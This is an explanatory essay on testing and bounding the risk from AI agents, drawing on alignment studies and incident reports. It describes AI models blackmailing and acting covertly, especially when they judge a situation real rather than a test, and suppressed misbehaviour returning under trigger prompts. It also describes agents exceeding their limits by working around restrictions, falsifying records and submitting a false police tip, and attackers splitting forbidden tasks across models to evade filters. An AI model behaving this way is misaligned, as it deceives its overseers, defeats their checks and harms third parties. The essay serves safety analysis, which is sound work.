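The five Claude models in this group interfered in 39 of their 100 runs and told the team each time. Claude Opus 4.7 interfered least often, in 2 of 20 runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 most often, in 13 of 20. All five belong to the generations for which Anthropic reports no blackmail. If their training is why they hid nothing, it carried over to honesty better than to following the team's decision.

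Twenty runs give only a rough estimate of a single model's rate. Even if the undesired action never occurs in those runs, the upper limit on its probability is 13.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's result of 11 in 20 has a 95% interval of about 34% to 74%.

These figures don't measure how often the models would fail in deployment, because Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures. They refined this one mainly on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so another model may have a low rate only because nobody tailored the scenario to it. They therefore advise against ranking models by these figures.

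The same model could also behave very differently from run to run. In one run of a scenario about a founder closing a company, GPT-5.5 sent investors a figure that the company's lawyer had not approved. It later removed the record of a $35,000 payment to the founder, and refused only when he asked it to falsify board minutes. In another run, it recognised the problem and refused to send the figure. In a third, it sent the figure, discovered the payment and then, against the founder's wishes, warned the investors. A tester who saw only the second run would have concluded that GPT-5.5 refuses to help with fraud.

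### Prompts that resemble the training data

Lynch and colleagues found failures by inventing scenarios, but testers can also use a model's training data to choose which situations to test. A model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, may also misbehave on unrelated subjects, for example by praising Nazis. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues examined three proposed remedies: mixing the bad examples with good ones, training on good examples afterwards, and adding a prompt to the bad examples that makes the behaviour look acceptable in context.

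All three remedies reduced misbehaviour on the standard questions, often to almost nothing, but much of it came back when the team changed the prompts to resemble the training data.

| Training | Misaligned answers, standard prompts | Misaligned answers, prompts resembling the training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% harmless recipes | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three sea-themed questions |
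| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% good conversations | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code and 10% good conversations | below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 good conversations | near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users requested for teaching | near 0% | 7.1% |

For the models trained on insecure code in the second, third and fourth rows, the only change was an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. The questions had nothing to do with programming; in one, for example, the user offered to grant the model a wish.

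This kind of trigger resembles Agent A's phrase, but it need not be rare. Programming agents routinely get requests to fill in code templates, which are unusual in chat tests. Suppose that 30% of such an agent's requests resembled the training data and that the agent misbehaved on 43.3% of them. It would then misbehave on at least 13% of all its requests, even though its rate on the standard test was about 2% or less.

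In the fourth row, further training on good conversations removed nearly all the misbehaviour, even with the Python instruction. The remaining 0.41% is about ten answers in 2,400, most of them to two of the eight questions. That is still about ten times the rate without the instruction.

A system prompt meant to prevent a behaviour can make it more common. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched details of Hitler's life, together with 3,000 harmless examples. During this training, the system prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Most of the resulting models never or almost never gave their name as Hitler without a system prompt, but they nearly always did with the training prompt. Many also gave that name when the prompt told them never to adopt any unexpected characters, presumably because it shared so many words with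 the training prompt.

Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, studied which prompts bring a suppressed behaviour back. They fine-tuned small Qwen models on bad advice, with a system prompt that called the model malicious and evil. The 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time on average without that prompt and 48.1% with it. The team compared two predictors of how strongly other prompts would bring the behaviour back: how similar the prompt's text was to the training prompt, and how similar the model's internal activations were to those during training.

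Similarity in activations predicted the effect better than similarity in text, with rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.67. In a second experiment, where the suppressed behaviour was writing in capital letters, the correlations were 0.90 and −0.24, so prompts with text more like the training prompt were, if anything, slightly weaker triggers. Developers could use such measurements to choose which prompts to test. But they would need to know which part of the training data to compare with, and the team has not shown that the similar activations cause the behaviour.

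These experiments measured answers to questions, and the researchers deliberately put the bad examples in the training data. Dubiński and colleagues argue that real training data can also contain some bad examples mixed in with many good ones, and that the same pattern may arise by accident.

### A zero that ends with the next update

Further training may also make a model misbehave on prompts that were safe before. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two open-weight models on documents about fictional characters who each had two unrelated habits. One character, Ducky, explains science in the style of a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. After training on the documents about Ducky, neither model discouraged friendships in any of 100 test answers.

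The team then trained the models on 1,000 examples of rubber-duck explanations, which contained nothing about friendship. The models began urging users to let their friendships lapse. Across three characters and both models, the habit left out of the second round of training rose from 0% to between 23% and 93%. Models that had the second round without the documents did not pick up that habit. One of the other characters was an alien who studies quantum mechanics to conquer humanity. Models trained only to show an interest in quantum mechanics began to say that conquest was their goal.

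The effect depended on the update. When the team trained Qwen3.5-9B to be interested in chemistry instead of quantum mechanics, the model talked of conquest only 10% of the time. The rate was between 0% and 10% across all the similar but unrelated habits they tried. A developer who finds one update harmless therefore can't assume that the next will be harmless too.

Reading the training data may not reveal the danger either. The team added documents about another character who also discourages friendships and who recommends whisky. No document linked rubber ducks with whisky, but after training on rubber-duck explanations, the model recommended whisky in 64% of its answers.

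Developers can look for such links before an update by asking the model to show one habit and watching for others. When the team told Qwen3.5-9B to show the first habit, the second appeared in 45% to 56% of answers, depending on the character. The team also blocked this known link by using unlearning to remove the second habit, which then stayed at 0% through the later training. But this works only if developers have already identified the habit they need to remove.

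The documents presented each pair of habits as an established fact, which probably made the links stronger than those in ordinary text. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether similar links arise in the much larger and more varied data used to train commercial models. Even so, the experiment supports treating a zero as a result about only the version of the model that was tested. When a company fine-tunes a model for its own use, it creates a new version that the original developer has usually not tested.

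### Models that recognise a test

All of these checks rely on a model behaving in a test as it would in the same situation in real use. A model that recognizes it is being tested (evaluation awareness) may behave differently, even if the test closely copies the real situation.

Anthropic looked for this effect in the blackmail scenario by telling Claude Opus 4 that it was in either an evaluation or a real deployment and asking it to work out which before acting. In 500 runs, the model concluded 324 times that it was in an evaluation and 107 times that the situation was real, and reached no conclusion in the rest. It blackmailed Kyle in 6.5% of the runs it judged to be evaluations and 55.1% of those it judged to be real.

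With rates like these, the overall blackmail rate depends heavily on how often the model classifies a run as a test. If it classified half of the runs as tests and the other half as real, the measured rate would be about 31%. If it classified 99% of them as tests, the rate would be about 7%, even though the model would be just as likely to blackmail someone in a situation it classified as real. Training that makes a model better at detecting tests can therefore look like training that makes it safer.

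In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research tried to train OpenAI's models not to deceive by teaching them to reason about rules against covert behaviour before acting. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) reports that the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4% on a broad set of tests unlike the training. It also presents evidence that awareness of being evaluated lowers this rate. Suppose a model never acts covertly when it suspects a test and does so 13% of the time otherwise. If it suspected a test in 97% of runs, its measured rate would be about 0.4%. We therefore can't tell from the fall alone how much of it comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests.

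Other evidence suggests that the effect varies. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models behave much the same when they write that they are in a test. The results for Opus 4 do not prove that the model's conclusion about whether it was in a test caused its behaviour, because something in its reasoning could have led to both that conclusion and the blackmail. Anthropic also warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its decisions.

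Awareness of being tested does not always make a model look safer. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it recognises that its actions there have no consequences. Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged the fictional experiment most often and also wrote most often that it might be in a test. But it acted covertly in 7 of the 12 runs where it wrote this and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to show whether suspecting a test made covert action more or less likely.

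Testers can try to make their tests more realistic. The UK AI Security Institute tried this when testing whether models would sabotage AI safety research, as *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes. The team reconstructed the tools and instructions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and had another model simulate the user and the tool results. To check how realistic the simulation was, they showed models one transcript from the Institute's real use of Claude Code and one simulated transcript of a similar task, and asked which was the test. The best model chose correctly 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

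The simulation was less convincing when the task offered an opportunity for sabotage, and all the models tested in this way judged those transcripts more test-like than real ones. Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment from suspicion caused by the task itself. They argue that the test can still predict a model's behaviour if the model would be just as suspicious of the same task in deployment. This argument works only if the model will meet such tasks in deployment about as often as in the test.

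The Institute found no confirmed sabotage by Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 or an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. An automated judge flagged some runs, but people reviewed a sample of these and found only false alarms. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned unprompted that it might be being tested in 36.3% of the runs where it could reason first, and the early Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. Souly and colleagues treat the result as initial evidence against a tendency to sabotage. They add that a model with such a tendency might act on it only when highly confident of not being caught, or wait for some other trigger.

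Replaying real conversations, as OpenAI does in its deployment simulations, removes some of the clues that a scenario is artificial. Testers can also look for suspicion that a model doesn't express. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could tell test prompts from deployment prompts using the internal activations of six open-weight models. Given one prompt of each kind, it would pick out the test prompt more than 70% of the time. But a difference in activations does not mean the model acts on it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which studied 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they state which aspect of awareness was measured.

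Researchers can also change a model's activations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Outside evaluators usually have no access to a model's internals, so they have to rely on what it writes. That evidence is becoming weaker. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so it may also be able to recognise a test without mentioning it.

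## Checking whether harm can happen without the named action

An agent that cannot take the named action may still cause the harm that made people worry about that action. Suppose software outside the model blocks every deletion command, so the probability of deletion is exactly zero. The first two premises of the argument then hold, but the third, that the harm cannot happen without the named action, is still unsettled.

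### The action and the outcome

Deleting a file is an action, and losing its contents is an outcome. If A is the named action and H is the harm, then

P(H) = P(A) · P(H given A) + P(not A) · P(H given not A).

If the probability of the named action, A, is exactly zero, the first term is also zero, leaving only the probability of harm when the agent does not take that action. A test that counts only deletions provides no evidence about this probability.

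An office agent barred from using the delete command can still lose a research group's data. It can save an empty file over a full one, let the backup lapse before a disk fails, or ask another program to delete the files. Suppose that without the block, the agent would delete needed files in 100 of 100,000 tasks and overwrite them in another 20. The block stops all 100 deletions. If the agent then gives up in 70 of those tasks and overwrites the files in the other 30, the number of tasks with data loss falls from 120 to 50, a drop of only 58%.

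In this example, the block also raises the number of harmful overwrites from 20 to 50. A developer who measured overwrites before adding the block would therefore underestimate how many occur afterward.

A tester can instead count outcomes by comparing the files before and after each run, whatever commands the agent used. This detects overwriting but misses the lapsed backup, because the files are still there on the day of the test and the loss comes months later.

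### Close substitutes

When a restriction blocks an agent's preferred way of reaching a goal, the agent may choose the most similar way that the restriction does not cover. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, called this the "nearest unblocked strategy". Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives the example of an imaginary AI that plans to make people happy by giving them heroin. Its programmers add a penalty for that, so it turns to cocaine, and then to inventing a drug that nobody has banned. Once the programmers penalise the AI for forcing any drug on people, it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay people to do it, and then to advertise heroin so that people take it voluntarily.

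Each patch prevents the action it names but leaves the AI's goal unchanged. Suppose the AI values heroin at 100, cocaine at 98 and telling jokes at 10. A penalty of 100 on heroin lowers its value to 0, so the AI picks cocaine. It would still pick cocaine if the penalty were a million.

According to Arbital, this pattern is expected only when the AI is searching for whatever serves its goal, the domain has too many similar options for anyone to list, and the programmers cannot specify exactly what they value. In noughts and crosses, banning the centre square leaves no near-equivalent, as anyone can confirm by checking all nine squares. An agent with a web browser has far more options. The reason for the original action matters too. Agent B deletes data through unlucky draws and is not looking for another way to do it, so blocking its deletions would prevent nearly all the harm they cause.

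The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected in a comment on the page that the argument applies mainly to systems that maximise an explicit goal minus a list of penalties. He doubted that anyone would build such a system, because it looked doomed. Yudkowsky replied that other designs would probably also end up maximising something over a rich set of options.

Current language-model agents sometimes look for a way around an obstacle. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of incident. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around the limits of its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's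 Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), most of the incidents were forms of what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

Anthropic happened to identify these cases, so they show that such substitution occurs on real websites but not how often. Anthropic judges that they had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September. Such substitution also doesn't require a hidden motive. Even in the more severe incidents, Anthropic found that the models kept trying to solve their assigned exercises, apart from some attempts to end the task.

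The company responded by changing Claude's training and suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The training change may make workarounds rarer. Cutting off the internet prevents harm to outside websites during those evaluations, even by routes nobody has thought of, as long as the isolation holds. Arbital similarly recommends letting an AI use only approved kinds of strategy, rather than everything except a list of forbidden ones.

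### Harm from permitted steps

If a rule limits each payment to $5,000, an agent can still transfer $98,000 in twenty payments of $4,900. A limit on the running total would prevent this, but many harms can't be measured by a total. Suppose an agent copies a project to a new server, marks the old version as replaced and starts the usual clean-up. If the copy missed some files without reporting an error, the clean-up deletes the only version of them, even though the agent had permission for every step.

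Text is even harder to check, because a secret can be split into parts that reveal nothing on their own. For example, the four-digit door code 7291 is the sum of 3805 and 3486. If someone picks the first number at random and subtracts it from the code to get the second, adding 10,000 if the result is negative, neither number alone carries any information about the code, but anyone who has both can add them to recover it. A judge that sees one number at a time therefore cannot detect the leak, however intelligent it is.

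In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argue that a knowledgeable attacker can break a forbidden request into permitted questions, ask them separately and assemble the answers. A filter that judges outputs one at a time fails even if it makes no mistakes, because each answer is permissible. They also argue that recognising forbidden meaning is undecidable in general, which means no algorithm can do it correctly in every case. This limit matters less in practice, because a filter can refuse anything it cannot classify. But to stop attackers from assembling permitted answers, it would have to refuse harmless questions that could be part of something harmful. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat the problem as one of computer security.

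A filter that remembers a user's earlier questions would catch some of these attempts, but the pieces can also come from different models. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt studied attackers who can use both a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that does not. The attacker gives the difficult but harmless parts of a task to the capable model and the easy but harmful parts to the weak one. In some experiments a person divided up the task, and in others the weak model wrote harmless questions for the capable model and used the answers to complete the original task. The combinations produced vulnerable code, hacking scripts, explicit images and manipulative tweets at much higher rates than either model alone.

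Suppose a task has one difficult part and one harmful part. In this invented example, the weak model completes the difficult part 5% of the time and the harmful part 95% of the time, so it finishes about 5% of such tasks on its own. The capable model completes the difficult part 90% of the time but always refuses the harmful part. If the capable model does the difficult part and the weak model does the harmful part, they finish about 86% of the tasks, and the capable model's rate of harmful output is still zero.

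The capable model's contribution to that harm depends on what else the attacker could use. If a textbook would solve the difficult part just as well, withholding the model changes little. The attack also requires a person who intends the harm, so the attack matters more for judging misuse than accidents in an office.

### Delegation

A permission usually belongs to an account or a program, so an agent that isn't allowed to delete files can ask a program that is. It could send a request to a second agent that manages storage, or tell a colleague that a folder is no longer needed. The log then records the deletion under another name, and the first agent's deletion count stays at zero. Security researchers call such a program a *confused deputy*, because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

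Developers can close part of this gap by attaching the first agent's restrictions to every request it sends, so that the storage agent refuses to delete anything on its behalf. This works only if every program that receives a request checks the restrictions, and it cannot stop the agent from persuading a person. One failure in Anthropic's case studies from summer 2026 involved an agent that coached a human proxy. The September incidents provide no evidence of delegation between agents, since Anthropic found only one instance of Claude in each and no attempt to coordinate with others.

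Testing each agent separately can miss harm they cause together. The office agent never deletes files because it doesn't have permission, and the storage agent never deletes files in its own tests because nobody asks it to. Testers have to run the two together and count the files the whole system loses.

### Failure to act

An agent can also cause harm by doing nothing. Suppose it must renew the backup service every month and has a 0.5% chance of forgetting each time. If nobody notices a lapse, the chance that the group is without a backup by the end of a year is 1 − 0.995¹², or about 6%. A shield can't prevent this failure by forbidding actions, and one that forbids too much could cause it by blocking the renewal.

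An agent that refuses every task would get a perfect score on any test that counts only harmful actions. To measure omissions, a tester has to put the agent in situations where it must act by a deadline and count how often it fails to. In deployment, a separate timer can alert a person when a task such as a renewal is late, so that no one has to rely on the agent to remember it.

Training against persistence may make omissions more common. An agent that has learned to stop at every obstacle might abandon a renewal after a minor error on the payment page. Developers therefore need to measure how often an agent abandons tasks it should finish, as well as how often it continues when it should stop.

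### Putting a limit on the harm itself

Because the same harm can happen in many ways, a developer might prefer to limit the probability of the harm directly. For lost files this is fairly simple. If an independent system copies everything each night to storage that neither the agent nor any program it can reach can alter, the owner loses at most a day's work, however the agent caused the loss. Backups can't undo other harms, such as a leaked document.

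*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail for the general case. Before each action, the guardrail estimates an upper limit on the probability that the action will violate a safety constraint, and it rejects the action if that limit is too high. It considers many theories of how the world works and what counts as harm, and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each as data arrive, so nobody has to write the constraint down.

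They compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, although nobody knows which. If the committee votes, the majority can overrule the member who correctly predicts a disaster. The guardrail instead uses the most pessimistic prediction among the theories that are still plausible. Suppose four theories make these predictions about one action.

| Theory | Probability of the theory, given the data | Probability of harm if the theory is true |
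|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 20% | 1% |
| 3 | 9% | 30% |
| 4 | 1% | 90% |

The weighted average probability of harm is 3.9%, so a guardrail that used the average and a 5% threshold would allow the action. But if theory 3 is true, the probability of harm is 30%.

To decide which theories are plausible, Bengio and colleagues rank them by probability. They keep a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. With α at 5%, they keep the first three theories and the limit is 30%, so the guardrail rejects the action. With α at 0.5%, they also keep the fourth and the limit is 90%.

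They prove that if α is smaller than δ times the initial probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the limit is at least as high as the true probability of harm for every action at every time. The proof does not assume that the observations are independent. They also prove a version without α for independent observations, but it holds only after an unspecified amount of data.

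The true theory must therefore be among those considered, with an initial probability above zero. Nobody can check this for an agent that works in the real world, and a low initial probability makes the guardrail very cautious. If the true theory's initial probability is one in a million, 95% confidence requires α to be below one in 20 million. The guardrail could then block an action because a theory with a probability of one in ten million predicts disaster.

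Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a simple game. An agent chooses among ten options up to 25 times and learns from the rewards which options pay best. If a reward exceeds a certain level, an explosion ends the game, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety. The agent considers every possible reward rule, at most 1,024 of them, so the true one is always included. It initially gives each rule the same probability.

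In 10,000 games per setting, the guardrail rejected almost every action when α was very small, so there were few explosions but little reward. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. With a large α, it usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a true 50% chance of causing an explosion, even though it overestimated the risk of many safer actions. A comparison guardrail that was given the true theory also had many explosions when its threshold was 10%, because the risk accumulates over repeated actions. If each of 25 actions carries a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%.

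When the guardrail rejects every option, the game ends. That is harmless in a game, but an agent in charge of backups cannot avoid harm by stopping. The guardrail would also have to estimate the harm of doing nothing, and the estimates for every choice might exceed the threshold.

An agent in an office would also face far more than 1,024 possible theories. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to estimate the probabilities and find the pessimistic theories, but the networks would make mistakes, and the agent might learn to exploit those mistakes. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. One planned use is as a guardrail that estimates the harm another agent's action would cause.

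### When the record of harm is wrong

The guardrail learns what is harmful from data that may leave some harms out. Bengio and colleagues compare two theories, one that predicts when harm occurs and one that predicts when somebody records it. As long as the records are correct, both theories make the same predictions, so no amount of data can distinguish them. If harm starts to go unrecorded, the data favour the second theory, even though the first is true.

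Suppose the two theories start out equally probable, and an action that causes harm 20% of the time is taken ten times with no harm recorded. The probability of this result is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, under the true theory, compared with 100% under a theory that predicts no recorded harm. The probability of the true theory therefore falls from 50% to about 10%. After thirty such actions it is about 0.1%, and the guardrail drops the true theory unless α is very small.

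Bengio and colleagues point out that with a small enough α, the guardrail is likely to keep considering both theories until the records first fail. If tampering with the records counts as harm under the true theory, the guardrail could then block an agent's first attempt to tamper. This does not help if the records were incomplete from the start, as they will be for a harm that nobody thought to look for. Calculator hacking was one such harm, though much milder than lost data.

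The false police tip that Fortune reported shows how easily harm could happen without the named action. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on an assignment to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude submitted a form saying it might have information about a case. Submitting forms is a normal part of using the web, so a list of forbidden actions might well omit it. The harm would have come from investigators spending time on a false lead, or from a grieving family hearing about it.

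The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, and for more than two months the only record was in the site's spam. A guardrail that learned from complaints would have classified the tip as harmless.

Recognising that harm is possible may not stop an agent from causing it. When Anthropic edited the transcript of one of the more severe incidents to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still took offensive actions. To prevent harm, a correct estimate of it therefore has to control a mechanism that can stop the agent.

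## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

Some risk usually remains after all these checks, and somebody has to decide whether it is small enough for a particular use of the agent. A good starting point is the expected harm over a period, such as a day:

expected harm = rate × exposure × severity.

Severity is the average harm from one failure, measured in a unit such as money or hours of work. If the harm can happen in several ways, each needs its own estimate, and the decision depends on the total of those estimates.

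### The same agent in two jobs

Suppose a national health archive uses an agent that takes ten million actions a day. The agent made no mistakes in a million independent trials, so the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is three in a million. At that rate, it would make about 30 mistakes a day.

In one job, the agent files scanned letters in patients' folders. If a clerk needs five minutes to find and move a misfiled letter, correcting 30 mistakes a day takes 150 minutes. The archive can accept these mistakes if the agent saves more time than that and clerks usually find misfiled letters before a doctor needs them.

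In another job, the agent permanently erases records that the archive no longer has to keep. A mistake in this job destroys a record that a patient may still need. The test result and the exposure are the same as before, but the archive could lose up to 30 records a day, or nearly 11,000 a year, with no way to recover them.

### A limit on even one occurrence

An unlikely disaster can have the same expected loss as a small, certain harm. For example, a certain loss of one record and a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million records both have an expected loss of one record. But an archive that loses everything can't learn from the mistake. For severe irreversible harms, it needs to limit the chance that the harm ever happens, as well as the expected loss.

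Suppose the archive wants a less than 1% chance that the agent will wipe all its records within ten years. If every action could do this, the agent would have about 37 billion opportunities, so the probability per action would have to be below one in 3.6 trillion. Showing this by testing alone would take about 11 trillion trials without a wipe, which is as many actions as the archive's agent performs in 3,000 years.

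Changing the job is easier. If software outside the model limits the agent to 1,000 erasures a day, the agent can't wipe millions of records overnight. At a failure rate of three in a million, it would also make only about one mistaken erasure a year. If the archive keeps erased records for another 90 days, it can restore any mistakenly erased record that somebody notices is missing within that time.

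Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) limits both the risk to each person and the risk of a single large accident. According to HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is generally unacceptable for members of the public, and a risk of 1 in a million or less is broadly acceptable. At a major industrial site, an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years.

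Suppose a million people live near a chemical plant, and once in 1,000 years an accident there would kill 50 of them. The average resident's risk of dying this way would be 1 in 20 million a year, far below the level HSE considers broadly acceptable, but the accident would still be five times more frequent than the separate limit on such accidents allows.

### Adding a second safeguard

If the archive has to erase far more than 1,000 records a day, it can have other software check each erasure. Suppose a program called the screener misses one mistaken erasure in 1,000. With up to 30 mistakes a day, about 11 a year would get past it. The archive then adds an auditor, which also misses one mistake in 1,000 on average. The probability that a mistake gets past both is

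P(screener misses) × P(auditor misses, given that the screener missed).

| Share of the screener's misses that the auditor also misses | Probability that both miss a mistake | Records lost, at 30 mistakes a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 1 in a million | One in 91 years |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | About one a year |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | About 11 a year |

Separate tests of the screener and the auditor can't show which row applies, because each misses one mistake in 1,000 in every row. The archive has to test the auditor on mistakes that the screener missed. If the auditor catches 100 out of 100, the upper limit on the share it misses is about 3%, so at most about 3 mistakes in 100,000 would get past both. Lowering that combined limit to one in a million would take about 3,000 of the screener's misses, and collecting them would take about three million mistaken erasures.

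The auditor is more likely to repeat the screener's misses if both use the same language model. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that when layers of protection share a model, an unfamiliar kind of input, an attacker's prompt or a tendency to invent facts can defeat several of them at once. Using different models helps only partly, because leading models learn from much of the same data and every layer examines the same plan. The archive could replace its auditor with an ordinary program that compares each record's retention date with today's date. This check would be more independent because the record's wording could not mislead it, though it would still fail if the date were wrong.

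Bensalem and colleagues propose a different kind of layering, in which each layer checks something different. In their example, a care-home robot has to visit residents in three rooms. Before it leaves, one layer checks its plan against the caregiver's instructions and the home's rules. Another checks the surroundings and finds that one room is off limits during a clinical procedure. A third limits the robot's speed and force as it moves. Even a perfect check of the plan can't replace the check of the surroundings, because that check needs information that arrives later.

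The robot is safe only if all three layers work, so overlapping failures make it safer, because fewer runs contain a failure. With the paper's illustrative success rates of 95%, 90% and 92%, all three layers work 78.7% of the time if their failures are independent and 90% of the time if the failures overlap as much as possible. In the archive, overlap makes losses more likely, because a record is lost only when both safeguards miss the same mistake. A reviewer therefore has to know whether the harm requires one safeguard to fail or all of them before multiplying any probabilities.

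### Numerical targets in other industries

Aviation regulators accept that parts fail and set stricter limits for failures with worse effects. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives these approximate limits.

| Effect of the failure | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Slightly smaller safety margins or some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
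| Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly with injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the last figure comes from an overall goal of less than one accident in 10 million hours. A large aircraft has roughly 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each may account for only a hundredth of the total. By the same reasoning, a developer who sets a limit on the total harm from an agent can't let one named action use up the whole limit.

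If one copy of the archive's agent takes 100 actions an hour, it would fail about three times in 10,000 hours at the test's upper limit for the failure rate. Under aircraft standards, that rate would be acceptable only for failures with the mildest effects. It is 300,000 times the limit for failures that kill several people.

The FAA also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, generally no matter how unlikely that failure is. It counts several failures as one if the manufacturer can't show that they are independent. Under that rule, a screener and an auditor that use the same model would count as one safeguard until somebody showed that they fail independently.

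The FAA does not currently consider it feasible to quantify the probability of errors by pilots or maintenance staff. If safety depends on a person's response, the manufacturer has to show that the person will notice the warning and have a reasonable chance of acting in time. A clerk who has to approve an erasure every few seconds would be a weak safeguard by that standard.

Industrial protection systems have similar targets. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* lists four levels, and the strictest allows between one failure per billion hours and one per 100 million hours.

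These targets only partly suit AI agents, because they mostly concern equipment faults, ordinary mistakes and the weather. The FAA's definition of an external event includes lightning and bird strikes but excludes sabotage. Engineers can measure how often lightning strikes, whereas a saboteur can look for an aircraft's weakest part.

Attackers look for the weakest part of an agent. Bensalem and colleagues cite a test of leading language models that had no separate monitor for requests outside their permitted subject area. The models failed to recognise 12% of such requests when users asked directly, and 71% when the requests were disguised. If two checks had these miss rates and failed independently, both would miss about 1.5% of the direct requests and 50% of the disguised ones. A target for the average failure rate per hour therefore offers little assurance about an agent that strangers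 can write to. A reviewer of such an agent needs to know how often attacks succeed and how many attempts an attacker can make.

Even without attackers, one industry's risk limits do not automatically apply to another. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, says other industries need not use exactly the same limits as nuclear, because hazards differ and people accept some more readily than others. HSE describes its own figures as guidelines to be applied with common sense. The FAA treats meeting its numerical targets as some evidence that a design is safe, but not necessarily enough.

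### Low stakes and high stakes

A developer who can correct an agent's mistakes as they appear needs less assurance in advance. Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. The developer can then judge the agent by its average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. When the inputs change, the agent may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the losses become serious. Christiano calls the other part of the alignment problem "handling catastrophes".

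He expresses the goal for low-stakes settings as a limit on how much worse the system does in total than one that behaves as intended. Up to a constant factor, the limit is

ρ · k · √T,

where ρ is the most that one decision can change the value of the outcome, k is the number of decisions the system makes before retraining takes effect, and T is the total number of decisions. Because of the square root, making four times as many decisions only doubles the limit, so the average loss per decision halves. Mathematicians have proved such limits for a simple class of learning problems. Christiano expects something similar for neural networks but doesn't prove it.

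The product ρ · k is the most damage the system can do before anyone corrects it, and it can be large even when each mistake is easy to repair. If the archive takes a week to retrain its filing agent, the agent makes 70 million decisions in that time. In the worst case it misfiles every letter, and correcting them at five minutes each would take 5.8 million hours. The possible damage is much smaller if staff would notice within minutes and could undo all the moves with one command.

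Some irreversible mistakes are low-stakes, such as losing a duplicate file. Erasing the only copy of a patient's record is more serious, because retraining the agent afterwards does not help that patient. A low average error rate and quick correction may be enough for an agent that files records, but if the agent can erase them, the archive has to prevent the mistake in advance or make it reversible.

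Christiano warns that low-stakes decisions can still add up to a great deal of harm. Retraining helps only if somebody recognises the mistakes, so if people can't understand what an AI system is doing, the situation may get worse in thousands of small steps without anyone stopping it.

### The cost of getting closer to zero

Suppose the archive adds a filter that blocks 99% of the agent's mistakes but also one legitimate action in 1,000. Out of ten million actions a day, it blocks about 10,000 legitimate ones to stop at most 30 mistakes. If a clerk takes a minute to check each blocked action, the checks take 167 hours a day, enough work for about 21 full-time clerks.

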